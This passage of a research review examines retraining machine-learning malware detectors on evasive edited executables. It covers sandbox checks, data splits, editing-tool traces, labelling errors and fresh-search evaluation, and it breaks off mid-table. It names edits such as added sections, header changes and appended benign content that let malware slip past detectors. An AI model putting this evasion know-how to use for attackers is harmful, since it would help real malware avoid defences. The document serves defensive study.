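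The opposite error is to accept a broken file. If neither the original nor the edited version shows harmful behaviour in the sandbox, their records match almost perfectly, even if the edit has destroyed the harmful part of the program. Repeating the runs doesn't expose the error. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by using only originals that had already shown harmful behaviour in the same sandbox. If an edited version then shows none, that suggests the edit damaged it. However, this approach excludes malware that never shows harmful behaviour in a sandbox.

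Kozák and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by testing on benign programs, which have no need to conceal their behaviour. But benign programs are also less likely to break the format's rules on purpose or to resist tampering, so malware may fare worse than they did. In the malware tests, adding bytes at the end of a file appeared to break two or three files in 48. Those programs may have read their own files, or may have behaved differently on the second run for unrelated reasons.

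If the check wrongly rejects a working file, the defender loses a training example and the measured evasion rate falls, making the detector look stronger than it is. Wrongly accepting a broken file raises the measured rate and adds a program that no longer works to the training set.

### How broken files distort the evasion rate and the training

Counting broken files as evasions inflates the evasion rate, and retraining the detector can change by how much. In this invented example, the original and retrained detectors catch the same 1,000 malicious files before any editing.

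| | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive files found | 300 | 200 |
| Of these, broken | 120 | 20 |
| Of these, working | 180 | 180 |
| Evasion rate, all files | 30% | 20% |
| Evasion rate, working files only | 18% | 18% |

Retraining seems to have cut the evasion rate by a third, yet an attacker has as many working files as before. The retrained detector has learned to recognise damage, for instance a section table that contradicts the rest of the file, and catches most of the broken files for that reason. The error can also run the other way. If retraining had removed only working files from the count, the overall rate would have understated the improvement. (The 18% is itself a low estimate, because a search that resumed after each failed check might find working versions of some of the other files.)

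A broken file can't do any harm, so the label "malicious" is doubtful. The detector may still learn something useful from it, because it contains most of the original malicious code and the content that caused the misclassification. Some defenders may also want to flag damaged malware. However, the detector may learn to treat damage itself as evidence of malice. Broken files enter the training set only with the malicious label, so unless the set also contains benign files with similar irregularities, the detector may flag unusual but legitimate programs. Traces left by the editing tool create a similar problem even in files that work.

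### Which retraining studies checked their files

Kozák and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier attacks on malware detectors and found that three had used a sandbox to confirm that files still worked and one had relied on manual analysis. They classed the other seven as unverified, including GAMMA and the work of Anderson and colleagues and of Fang and colleagues. Fang and colleagues built both a detector and a reinforcement-learning attacker, then retrained the detector on the attacker's files. Wang and Miikkulainen (2020), in *MDEA*, retrained MalConv on files from an evolutionary search that used ten kinds of edit, modelled on gym-malware's.

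| Retraining study | Source of the edits | Evidence that the files worked |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Gym-malware | Eight of ten VirusShare files ran; no reported check of the 1,543 ransomware files used in retraining |
| Fang and colleagues | Their own attacker | None, according to Kozák and colleagues |
| Wang and Miikkulainen | Ten edits modelled on gym-malware's | No reported check |
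| *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* | MAB-Malware | No reported check; Song and colleagues tested the tool's single edits |

None of the four papers reports a sandbox check of the files it used for training. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* offers nearly 78,000 edited files for uses that include hardening detectors, but it also leaves functionality checks out of its scope. Pesidious made almost half of the files in the dataset's larger collection, and its success rate in the tests on benign files ranged from 42% to 99%, depending on the edit.

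The missing check matters most for Anderson and colleagues. In their test on ransomware, the agent's most common successful edit was renaming a section. Renaming left 89% of benign programs working in one test of gym-malware and 23% of malware working in the other. If renaming had produced all 1,543 training files, about 170 would be broken at the 89% rate and nearly 1,200 at the 23% rate. Wang and Miikkulainen acknowledge that it is very hard to devise new edits that preserve a program's function, but they evaluate each candidate only by the detector's score.

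*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* gives more reason to think its evasive files still work. Its equations require every edit to leave the file's behaviour unchanged, and it relies on MAB-Malware to meet that condition. MAB-Malware usually needs only one or two edits per file, so most of the files probably work. But the experiments use only three malware families, with 250 samples from each. Members of a family share much of their code, so an edit that breaks one may break nearly all of them, and a 96% average over mixed malware doesn't rule that out. Running a few dozen edited files from each family in a sandbox would reveal a failure on that scale.

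## Assembling the training set

The next step is to combine the files that pass the sandbox check with the original training data. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later because several lower the measured evasion rate without making the detector harder to evade.

### Splitting the originals before editing

An edited program shares most of its bytes with its original and with the original's other edited versions. If one version is in the training set and another is in the test set, the detector can catch the test file just by recognising the program. Splitting the finished files at random makes this overlap almost certain. If each original has five edited versions and 80% of the files go into training, the chance that the other four versions of a test file are all in the test set too is only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The defender should therefore split the originals first and then edit each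 part separately.

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* divides the original files into training, validation and test sets before any search begins, and collects evasive files for retraining only from the training malware. It runs the search on the test malware only for the final evaluation, against the newly trained detector.

If the search trains an agent, the agent needs malware that is not in the detector's training set. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Samples against Ensemble Learning-based Windows PE Malware* (2023) trains its target detectors on 40,000 benign and 40,000 malicious files, trains its agent on 1,600 other malicious files, and tests the system on 2,000 more. A search that starts from new malware also probably finds more evasions, because a detector is usually most confident about files it was trained on.

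Splitting by original does not help much if the originals are near copies of each other. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* trained one classifier on malware from 17 families. The classifier caught 99.2% of the malware in its own test set but only 27.5% in a more varied collection, which the paper attributes to the similarity of the training files. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) splits by date instead, reserving the ten most recent files of each family for testing. This is closer to deployment, where a detector scans files newer than its training data.

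### How many versions of each original to keep

A search that stops at the first evasion yields at most one evasive version of each original, unless it searches the same file again. Anderson and colleagues saved every evasive file that their agent found in training. The ransomware agent trained on about 2,400 originals for 50,000 edits, with at most ten edits per game, so it played at least 5,000 games, or at least two per original on average. The 1,543 evasive files therefore probably include several versions of some programs.

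*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* keeps one version of each original. Among the candidates from all its generators that are at most 1.5 times the size of the original, it takes the one with the lowest EMBER score. If that file does not evade EMBER, the size limit no longer applies. This rule reduced 106,394 candidates to 44,347 files in the collection labelled by family, and 96,966 to 33,596 in the collection labelled by type. Choosing the lowest score brings the selected files closer to the inner maximization of adversarial training, at least for EMBER.

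Anyone who trains on this dataset should filter it first. EMBER detected only 42.1% of the originals in the first collection and 73.4% in the second, but the dataset also includes edited versions of the originals it missed. Of the 77,943 files, 41,680 (53%) are strictly evasive, meaning that EMBER detected the original but misses the edited version. Editing had the opposite effect on another 3,219, which EMBER detects only in their edited form. The dataset includes the scores needed to filter it.

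Rullo tested whether having more evasive versions of each original file improves the training data. The experiment imitated a new malware campaign, where a defender has only a few files. It used 57 families from BODMAS, a public malware collection, and trained MalConv on five files from one target family plus all earlier files from the other families. Rullo then edited the five files with eleven attacks from a public research library. Six of the attacks use gradients, and the other five are genetic searches based on GAMMA. Each attack continued after the first evasion and kept every further version that evaded MalConv, up to 15 iterations for the gradient attacks and 80 for the genetic ones.

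The 285 originals produced 4,336 evasive files, an average of about 15 each, but the counts varied widely by attack and family. One genetic attack, which inserts benign content in front of a section, produced 2,443 of the files, and another produced seven. Totals per family ranged from 2 to 155.

Rullo then fine-tuned MalConv on the files from one attack at a time and tested it on the family's ten reserved files. The table gives results for Vflooder and Mira. The original model caught one of ten Vflooder files and nine of ten Mira files.

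| Edits in the added files | Vflooder: files added | Vflooder: caught of 10 | Mira: files added | Mira: caught of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended header | 5 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Changed unused bytes | 6 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Benign content at the end | 36 | 10 | 22 | 9 |
| Benign content before a section | 49 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| All attacks that fell short of 10, combined | 55 | 4 | 39 | 9 |

For Vflooder, retraining on five files of one kind helped more than retraining on 49 of another. Rullo attributes this to the 49 files lying close together in the model's internal representation, while the more useful ones lie farther from the originals. The Mira results add little, because they differ by a single test file. Rullo picked these two families as extreme cases, so the table shows that a large set of evasive files can be nearly useless, but not how often this happens. Rullo also skipped the sandbox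 check, reasoning that training data need not run, so some of these files may be broken.

### Phantomware: training without edited files

Phantomware, Rullo's proposed method, works on embeddings instead of editing programs. Embeddings are the lists of 128 numbers that MalConv computes just before its final layer, and Phantomware makes new ones as follows.

1. Select 2,000 benign embeddings as starting points, half of them close to the target family's malware and half at the outer edge of the benign files.
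2. For each position i in the list, compute dᵢ, the family's mean minus the mean of the starting points.
3. Compute a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which is larger where the difference between the two means is large relative to the spread within each group.
4. Move a starting point g to g + αΔ, where Δᵢ = dᵢwᵢ and α is a random number between 0.1 and 1.
5. Label the result malicious.

Suppose there are only two positions, and g is (0.2, 0.5), d is (0.6, 0.1) and w is (1, 0.2). Then Δ is (0.6, 0.02), and with α = 0.5 the new embedding is (0.5, 0.51). It has moved towards the malware mainly in the first position, which best separates the two groups.

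Phantomware always produces as many embeddings as the defender wants, even from a single malicious file, whereas a search for evasive files may find none. Training with 50 new embeddings per family raised the number of reserved files caught from 510 to 558 of 570. The original model already caught all 340 files from 34 families, so all of the gain came from the other 23, where detection rose from 170 of 230 files (74%) to 218 (95%). Using 500 embeddings instead of 50 made little difference. Training on the edited files from all eleven attacks worked about as well as Phantomware, except in five families where Phantomware did better.

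Both methods also raised the false positive rate, from below 1% for the original model to between 1% and 8% with Phantomware and above 10% for three families with the edited files. Rullo did not compare the models at equal false positive rates, so part of the gain may come from flagging more files of every kind. An embedding made this way also may not correspond to any possible program, and training on it can teach the detector to flag a region that contains only benign files. Rullo fine-tuned a separate model for each family, so the results do not show how well a single detector would perform with additions for all 23 families.

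The fine-tuned models caught 1,886 of the 1,961 files (96%) that the attacks had edited to evade the original MalConv. The attacks never queried the fine-tuned models, so this result doesn't predict how well a new search against those models would do.

### What share of the set to give the harvest

Anderson and colleagues tried one share, 1.5%, whereas *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* tried nine, from 0.1% to 20%. When labelled correctly, the added files lowered the evasion rate at almost every share, and in the collection labelled by type, larger shares lowered it further. Performance on ordinary files, measured by the F1 score, barely changed. F1 combines the fraction of malware caught with the fraction of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. In the collection labelled by family, F1 stayed between 0.9959 and 0.9966 at all nine shares.

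Replacing ordinary training files with edited ones is riskier than adding edited files to the set. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Kozák and Jureček, 2025) tested replacement in training sets of 2,000 files, apparently giving the edited files their true labels. Without edited files, a tree-based detector caught 62.4% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. With 10% edited malware, it caught between 59.8% and 63.8%, depending on the generator used. Detection fell more often than it rose, though the changes were small and the detector was weak to begin with.

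The number of files can also be a poor guide to their influence. Rullo fine-tuned on 50 synthetic embeddings and about 2,000 real files, so the embeddings made up 2.4% of the set. But the training procedure averages the loss over each group separately and counts the synthetic group twice:

total loss = (average loss on real files) + 2 × (average loss on synthetic embeddings)

The embeddings therefore have two thirds of the weight, which helps explain why so few of them changed the false positive rate so much. A defender who reports a mixing ratio should also report the weights.

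### Traces of the editing tool

Anderson and colleagues found that the software library behind gym-malware had left unusual section names in their evasive files. Their detector uses section names as evidence, and every edited file in the training set was labelled malicious, so the unusual names predicted that label almost perfectly. The retrained detector could therefore learn to detect edits made by this library instead of malware.

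A detector that has learned this will do very well when the defender attacks it again with the same tool. An attacker who uses a different editor doesn't leave the same names, so they are no worse off than before. The detector may also flag legitimate programs that a developer has processed with the library. Learning these names may partly explain the retraining result of Anderson and colleagues, because they used the same library to make the training and test files.

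Other libraries can cause the same problem, as can features other than section names. Any regularity that appears in all the harvested files and in few benign ones can become a shortcut, which statisticians call a spurious correlation. Examples include padding of a typical length or a particular inconsistency in the headers. In *How to train your antivirus*, Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in part of a commercial antivirus company's pipeline, which classifies reports of how programs behave when they run.

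A control can detect the problem.

1. Set aside benign files that the detector has never seen.
2. Edit one copy of each with the same tool and the same mix of edits as in the harvest.
3. Open and save another copy with the tool, without making any deliberate edit.
4. Measure the false positive rate of the original and the retrained detector on all three versions.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

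| Benign files | False positives, original detector | False positives, retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Opened and saved | 0.2% | 9% |
| Edited | 0.3% | 11% |

An ordinary test would use only the top row and so would reveal no problem. The files in the middle row contain no deliberate edits, so that row shows that the retrained detector reacts to the tool itself. The column for the original detector is needed because edits can cause false alarms even without retraining.

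The published work seems to lack this control. Anderson and colleagues warned other researchers about the traces but did not investigate them because that was outside the scope of their paper. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* and Rullo test for false alarms only on ordinary benign files.

The closest work is by Kozák and Jureček, who reversed several malware generators, including MAB-Malware and GAMMA, so that the search edits benign programs until the detector flags them. A tree-based detector flagged 84% of the benign files that the reversed MAB-Malware modified. Kozák and Jureček then trained new detectors on such files but tested them on the unedited files of the EMBER test set, so they did not measure whether edited benign files set off more alarms after training. The reversed search also looks for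 edits that make a file seem malicious, while the control should contain the edits that appear in the harvest.

If the control fails, the defender can add edited benign files to the training set, labeled "benign", so that the trace no longer predicts the label. One result from Kozák and Jureček suggests that this does little harm to detection. In sets of 30,000 files with 10% contamination, the detector caught 86.4% of malware at a false positive rate of 1% when the edited files were a mixture of benign and malicious, and 86.1% when they were all malicious. With only benign edited files, it caught 83.9%. Testing on malware edited with a different tool is a useful second check, because a detector that relies on the trace will miss more of it.

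### What a wrong label costs

The defender can reliably label a harvested file as malware if they record where it came from, because the original was known malware. But if a company labels incoming files automatically with another classifier, an evasive file may fool that classifier too and enter the training set as benign.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* simulates this. For each of its two collections, it trains 99 tree-based classifiers on EMBER features, one for each combination of the nine shares of edited files and eleven labeling error rates from 0% to 100%. It then measures how many held-out edited files each classifier labels benign. This measure differs from the evasion rate defined earlier because it involves no new search and also includes files whose originals the classifier missed.

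In the collection labelled by family, the classifier trained without edited files missed 26.1% of the edited test files. The classifier trained on data containing 0.5% edited files labelled benign missed 92.8%. Both had an F1 score of 0.9960 on ordinary files, so a defender who tested only on those would have seen no difference. The test data therefore needs to include edited files with reliable labels.

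A few labelling errors are tolerable. The added files still reduced evasion with one label in ten wrong, but increased it at every share tested with two in ten wrong. In the collection labelled by type, where the evasion rate started much higher, at 72.9%, the added files still helped when two labels in ten were wrong.

The jump to 92.8% may be larger than a commercial vendor would see, because it comes from the 17-family collection with many similar files, where a wrong label on one file can easily affect its near copies. The split between training and test data also raises doubt, since the paper describes no step that keeps an edited file in the same part as its original. The experiment also predates the discovery of duplicate outputs from Pesidious, so some test files may have exact copies in the training data. According to the paper, these duplicates should have only a minor effect.

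### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

Once the set is assembled, the defender can train a new model on all of it or adjust the existing one. Defenders who use decision trees usually train a new model. A tree's tests are fixed once training has chosen them, and each boosted tree depends on the earlier ones, so there is no simple way to adjust the whole model to a few new files. Anderson and colleagues retrained their boosted trees on the full enlarged set. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* also trains on the full set in every round, using a random forest, which is a collection of trees that vote. Full retraining is practical here because trees train much faster than networks.

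Neural networks are easier to adjust, because training can continue from the current parameters. Rullo updates only the final layer of MalConv and freezes the rest, which preserves what the network has learned about real files. But the final layer's only input is 128 numbers from the frozen layers. If those numbers are nearly the same for an evasive file and a benign file, no change to the final layer can separate the two, and the earlier layers must be trained too.

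Fine-tuning a network only on evasive files can make it worse at detecting older malware. Ling and colleagues note that some studies retrain with the original training data and others without it. Rullo keeps only about 2,000 real files. Half lie near the boundary between benign and malicious, where errors are most likely, and half are typical examples of each class. Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) propose leaving the existing model unchanged and adding a second detector, EXE-scanner. According to Rullo, EXE-scanner is trained only on evasive files and checks the files that the existing detector lets through.

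### Keeping earlier harvests

A defender who retrains repeatedly must decide whether to keep the evasive files found in earlier rounds. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* keeps them all and restarts each search from the same training malware. If the defender kept only the files from the latest round, a new detector could lose its defence against older edits, and an attacker could use those edits again.

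Keeping the edited files from every round gradually raises their share of the training set. If each round adds 1,500 files to an original 100,000, edited files make up 7% of the set after five rounds and 23% after twenty, which is more than the largest share tested in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. The added files also come from the same originals each time, so the set's variety grows more slowly than its size. A defender can limit this by adding new ordinary malware and benign files at the same pace.

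Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, in *Understanding Regression in Continual Learning for Malware Detection*, consider it impractical to store all past data and study methods that update a detector without it. These methods risk new errors on files that the old detector classified correctly. Storage needs depend on the detector. An EMBER 2018 vector of 2,381 numbers takes about 10 kilobytes at four bytes per number, so a million files need about 10 gigabytes. A detector that reads raw bytes needs the files themselves, which can take a hundred times as much space or more. For such detectors, a defender can keep a varied selection of the evasive files from each past search, since Rullo's results for Vflooder suggest that a few well-chosen files can be more useful than dozens of similar ones.

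## What one round of retraining achieved

In published tests, one round of retraining has achieved anything from a small fall in evasion to near-complete protection, but the tests differ greatly in difficulty. In 2023, Kozák and colleagues still described retraining on generated files as a possible defence that needed more research.

### Three ways to attack the retrained detector

The easiest test of the retrained detector f₁ uses replayed files, either the harvested files or files the same tool made from other originals. If f₁ catches the harvested files, the training has taken effect, and if it also catches the others, what it learned carries over to new programs. Neither result reveals f₁'s other weak points.

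A frozen attacker may query f₁ for labels to determine when to stop, but it still chooses edits based on what it learned from the original detector f₀. A fresh search chooses edits using f₁'s outputs.

The last two tests can give very different results. Suppose edit A gets 20% of files past f₀ and edit B gets 18% past it, so a policy trained on f₀ learns to choose A. Retraining on its output cuts A's success to 2% and leaves B's unchanged. The frozen attacker keeps choosing A and now succeeds with 2% of files, which suggests that retraining has removed 90% of the evasions. A fresh search chooses B instead and succeeds with 18%, a reduction of only 10%.

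A detector with a high evasion rate in any of the three tests is vulnerable, because a real attacker can use whichever method works.

### Replayed files: large gains from a low starting point

In *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Imran, Appice and Malerba (2024) tested retraining on files made in advance. They collected 13,541 malicious files from 2021 to 2023 and 13,494 benign files from 2017 and 2018, then ran five attacks on a version of MalConv trained on EMBER's files. Four use gradients to set bytes in the header or in unused areas, and the fifth is GAMMA. The attacks produced 28,730 files that evaded MalConv.

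Imran and colleagues retrained a different detector, a set of boosted decision trees using EMBER features. They divided the collection into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and rotated the parts so that every file was tested once. They trained one model on ordinary files only and, for each attack, another model that also used edited versions of the malware in its training parts. The test files were edited versions of originals that were not in those parts.

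Imran and colleagues counted the edited files that each model missed.

| Edits | Edited files tested | Missed after ordinary training | Missed after adding edited files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended header | 7,951 | 35 | 15 |
| Changed header bytes | 6,115 | 24 | 22 |
| Content before the first section | 3,423 | 17 | 19 |
| Padding and unused space | 4,384 | 21 | 21 |
| Benign sections added by GAMMA | 6,857 | 75 | 2 |

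Retraining on GAMMA's files removed 73 of 75 misses. False alarms rose only from 62 to 69 among the 13,494 benign files, so a general tendency to flag more files can't explain much of that gain. The model trained on files with extended headers also missed fewer of them. Retraining made almost no difference for the other three attacks.

The trees already caught 98.9% of GAMMA's files before they were trained on any edited files. Most were easy to detect because the attacks had adapted them to MalConv and never queried the trees. A new search against the trees would have started from a much higher evasion rate, and the experiment did not measure how far retraining would have lowered it.

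Most of the improvement also seems to have come from training on newer ordinary files. Imran and colleagues first tested the published EMBER trees, which had been trained on older files. Those trees missed at least 1,266 of GAMMA's files. Training new trees on ordinary files from the 2024 collection, without any edited malware, reduced that number to 75. A defender who compared the published trees with the final detector would mistakenly credit the edited files with most of the improvement.

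Even that improvement may be partly due to how Imran and colleagues built the collection. The benign files are several years older than the malicious ones and come from a different source. A detector can use signs of age or origin to separate the two groups, and many edits leave those signs in place. The trees caught 99.6% of unedited malware in this test, which is unusually high.

Imran and colleagues also used SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a decision, to examine how the retrained trees detected GAMMA files that the ordinary trees had missed. One feature that gained influence ranged from 3 to 40 across these files, and its position in EMBER's feature list suggests that it is the number of sections. GAMMA adds sections in this experiment, so a high count is a good sign that GAMMA has edited the file. An attacker who added the same benign content to the end of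 the file instead would leave the count unchanged.

*Adversarial Training to Improve Accuracy and Robustness*, by Lobascio, Andresini and colleagues (2025), comes from the same research group and describes the gain as slight. It also notes that accuracy on ordinary files fell and that each experiment used the same category of edit for training and testing. There is also little evidence that the edited files worked. Imran and colleagues ran ten files from each attack in a sandbox and all of them worked, but ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

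Rullo also used replayed files to measure the 96% detection rate, testing on files edited to evade the original MalConv. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* measured its lower miss rates on replayed files too.

### A frozen attacker: from 12% to 8%

After retraining the boosted trees on 1,543 evasive ransomware files, Anderson and colleagues gave them a harder test. The agent that had learned from the original trees edited the same 200 held-back ransomware files as before. Its evasion rate fell from 12% to 8%, which the paper describes as a 33% drop in effectiveness.

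With so few files, the difference is uncertain. If the two rates are treated as independent results on 200 files each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 200) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that on either side, so the fall is 4 points plus or minus 6. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 2. Each test counted fewer than 200 files, because Anderson and colleagues skipped files that the detector missed before any editing. With 180 files in each test, the margin would be 6.2 points.

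Both tests used the same 200 files, so a file-by-file comparison could show better than the totals whether the drop was due to chance. Rates of 12% and 8% correspond to about 24 and 16 files. If all 16 were among the original 24, then eight files stopped evading the detector and none started. Chance would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. But if 16 files stopped evading and eight others started, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. Anderson and colleagues give only the totals. The agent's edits are also partly random, so some files would probably have different outcomes in a second run against the same detector.

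A real fall in evasion could still have causes other than resistance to the edits. The added files were all ransomware, whereas the original training set was a general mixture, so the new detector may have learned more about ransomware. Anderson and colleagues tried to rule this out by counting only files that the detector caught unedited. But extra ransomware in training can also raise the scores of those files, so that an edit has to lower the score further to reach the threshold. Training a second copy of the detector on the original set plus 1,543 unedited ransomware files would have separated the two effects. The detector could also have learned to recognize the section names that the editing library left in both the training and test files.

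The frozen agent was a weak attacker from the start. Random edits had let 9% of the same ransomware evade the original detector, close to the agent's 8% against the retrained one. Anderson and colleagues don't report testing random edits against the retrained detector. That would have been the simplest new attack, since random choice doesn't depend on what worked against the original detector.

They cite a less encouraging precedent. MalGAN, an attack by Hu and Tan, works on a detector's features instead of program files. Hu and Tan evaluated it using only imported functions as features. They reported complete success against their target detector and found that retraining it on the evasive examples had limited effect.

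### MDEA: better accuracy, unknown evasion

MDEA, by Wang and Miikkulainen, retrains repeatedly, but it belongs with the one-round results because the paper reports no separate attack on the final detector. Its target is MalConv. Wang and Miikkulainen collected 7,371 malicious files from VirusShare and 6,917 benign files from websites. They trained the detector on nine tenths of these files, validated it on the rest, and kept another 100 malicious files to check for overfitting.

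The loop works as follows.

1. For a malicious file that MalConv detects, create a population of random edit sequences, each with settings such as how many bytes to add.
2. Apply each sequence to the file and record how benign MalConv considers the result.
3. Combine good sequences by taking each element from either parent with equal probability, then shuffle some elements and replace others.
4. Keep the best sequences and repeat until the benign score is high enough or the search reaches its limit.
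5. Add the evasive files to the training set, retrain MalConv and search again.

Later edits can't reverse some earlier ones, such as removing a program's digital signature. If such an edit comes early in a sequence, all the sequence's descendants inherit it and have fewer options left. Wang and Miikkulainen call these lines of descent "dead species". They made irreversible edits less likely, which raised average accuracy by one percentage point but only delayed the problem.

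Over ten cycles, the detector's accuracy rose from 90% to about 93%, with a temporary drop in the fourth. When Wang and Miikkulainen trained on randomly edited malware instead, accuracy never exceeded 91.2%. Larger evolved edits were also more useful, with a marked improvement between 8,000 and 12,000 modified bytes that random edits did not show.

Accuracy is the share of all files, malicious and benign, that the detector labels correctly. It can rise even when malware evades the detector as often as before, as in this invented example with 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files.

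| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign files labelled correctly | 900 | 900 |
| Unedited malware caught | 900 | 960 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 93% |
| Caught files that a fresh search gets through | 450 | 480 |
| Evasion rate | 50% | 50% |

After retraining, the detector is better at detecting ordinary malware, but the search still finds files that evade it half the time. Longer training alone could also have raised accuracy. MDEA counts a file as benign when MalConv's benign output exceeds 0.5, and Wang and Miikkulainen don't report how many false alarms this cutoff produced before or after retraining.

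Wang and Miikkulainen also don't specify which files the accuracy figures come from. If the figures come from the validation set of about 1,430 files, the margin of error is about two points, so the rise of three points exceeds it but the gap of 1.8 points between evolved and random edits does not. They list a closer study of randomly modified malware as future work, needed to establish how much the evolutionary search contributes. If the figures come from the 100 extra files, a rise of three points is three files, and "accuracy" is the detection rate because all 100 are malicious.

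MDEA could have provided better evidence with little extra work by reporting how many files evaded the detector in each cycle. Every cycle ran a new search against the latest detector, so these counts would have given an evasion rate, at least for the training malware. Without them, the rise to 93% does not support the paper's conclusion that detectors of this kind can defend against adversarial attacks.

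### A fresh search: from 12.9% to 5.1%

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, did run a new attack on each retrained model. Their detector, AdvDA, adapts to changes in malware over time. It turns each file into an image and classifies it with a neural network. At each monthly update, it trains on a fixed set of older files and 500 labelled files from the current month, and learns to represent the two groups similarly. Li and colleagues made five such updates with files from 2024 and tested each updated model on the following month's malware.

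The attack was MalGuise, a tree search that uses the detector's score. It changes how control passes between parts of a program's code without changing what the program does. Li and colleagues first ran it against the undefended AdvDA. They then replaced the recent malware in the training set with the evasive versions MalGuise produced and continued training the existing model. In a second variant, they replaced the older malware with evasive versions too. Finally, they ran MalGuise again on test malware, using each new model's scores.

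They also set three new thresholds for every model, at false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on benign files held back from training. These rates are above the production limit that Nguyen and colleagues give. The table shows averages over the five months and the three thresholds.

| Malware replaced by evasive versions | Evasion rate, fresh search | Unedited malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 70.3% |
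| Recent malware | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Recent and older malware | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Replacing only the recent malware cut the evasion rate by 60% with almost no loss in ordinary detection. This is much stronger evidence than the fall in Anderson and colleagues' test, because here the attacker could react to the new detector. But the results varied a lot between months, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points for the undefended model, so five months give only a rough estimate of the gain.

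The model with the lowest evasion rate is the worst of the three in practice. Multiplying the share of malware each model catches by the share that does not evade it gives a rough estimate of how much malware it would stop if every file were edited. That estimate is 61% for the undefended model, 66% after replacing recent malware and 30% after replacing both recent and older malware. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in ordinary detection to the edited older files, which resemble neither unedited malware nor the newer files the detector has to classify. Adding the evasive versions while keeping the originals might have prevented the drop.

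Those estimates are rough because Li and colleagues measured evasion on a restricted set of files. To compare the nine models in their study fairly, on the same files, they attacked only malware that every model caught before it was edited. This left between 54 and 541 files for each month and threshold. A file that all nine models catch probably scores well above most of their thresholds, which makes it harder to disguise. Evasion rates would probably be higher on all the malware that a given model catches.

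AdvDA also resisted MalGuise unusually well before retraining. When Li and colleagues ran the same attack on MalConv at a false positive rate of 1%, more than 90% of the files evaded detection. They think AdvDA's image network is insensitive to small, local changes in a program. The reduction from 12.9% to 5.1% on AdvDA therefore does not show what retraining would do for a detector that MalGuise evades nearly every time.

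The gain did not extend to projected gradient descent (PGD), a different kind of attack that follows the detector's gradient to shift the image's pixels slightly. In Li and colleagues' tests, PGD evaded both retrained models every time, as it had the undefended one. It is a less realistic threat than MalGuise, because an altered image may not correspond to any working program. Training on PGD images transferred no better to MalGuise, which still succeeded between 10% and 15% of the time. Li and colleagues did not test a second search tool that edits program files, though that test would be more relevant to a defender.

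The one-round results for the malware families Mokes, Strab and DCRat in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* also come from a new search.

A fresh search can still miss evasive files if it is too short. Li and colleagues limited MalGuise to 240 search steps per file, both when collecting files for retraining and in the final test. They argue that much larger budgets would take too long for a real attacker. Their PGD experiments show why the attack budget matters. One model trained on small pixel changes let through 3.2% of files when the attack was limited to changes of that size, but 75.9% when it could change each pixel four times as much. They ran no comparable test with a longer MalGuise search, so the 5.1% holds for an attacker who stops after 240 steps.

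## Retraining over several rounds against a new search

After one round of retraining, an attacker can study the new detector as easily as the old one. The defender therefore repeats the search and retraining until a new search finds few or no evasive files. Published tests of this method report evasion rates at or near zero, but most used the same search tool that supplied the training files.

### Alternating best responses

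Game theory models the loop as a game between an attacker and a defender with opposite interests. A player's best response is the move that works best against the opponent's current move. Each search looks for the attacker's best response to the current detector, and each training run looks for the defender's best response to the files found so far. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own move, so further rounds would achieve nothing. At an ε-Nash equilibrium, neither can gain more than a small amount ε by doing so.

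The loop of search and retraining may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose an attacker has two edits, A and B, and the evasion rate depends on which of them the detector saw in training (the figures are invented).

| Evasive files in training | Evasion rate, edit A | Evasion rate, edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edit A only | 5% | 60% |
| Edit B only | 60% | 5% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |

If the defender trains only on the latest harvest, the attacker switches edits after every update. A fresh search then finds 60% evasion after every round, while replaying the latest harvest shows only 5%. If the defender trains on both harvests, the result is the detector in the bottom row, and evasion settles at 20%. Such a detector is possible only if some feature still distinguishes the malware from benign files after either edit.

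*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) shows that alternating best responses can fail to converge even in a simple linear game. Non-robust features, which help to classify ordinary examples but which an attacker can change, cause this failure. The game does have an equilibrium, and every equilibrium selects the same classifier, which was robust in the paper's experiments. The paper also studies avoiding the alternation by putting a formula for the attacker's best move into the training objective. No such formula is known for edits to a program classified by a hundred decision trees, so the defender has to alternate between searching for evasive files and retraining, and check whether the evasion rate settles.

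### Three malware families and one search tool

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, by Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, is the most direct test on Windows malware. It compares no retraining, one round of retraining and several rounds. For each of the three malware families, they trained a separate random forest on EMBER features, with 250 malicious and 250 benign samples. MAB-Malware attacked each new forest, and the evasive files it found in every round stayed in the training set. The final results come from a new search on held-out malware.

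| Family | Evasion rate, no retraining | After one round | After several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
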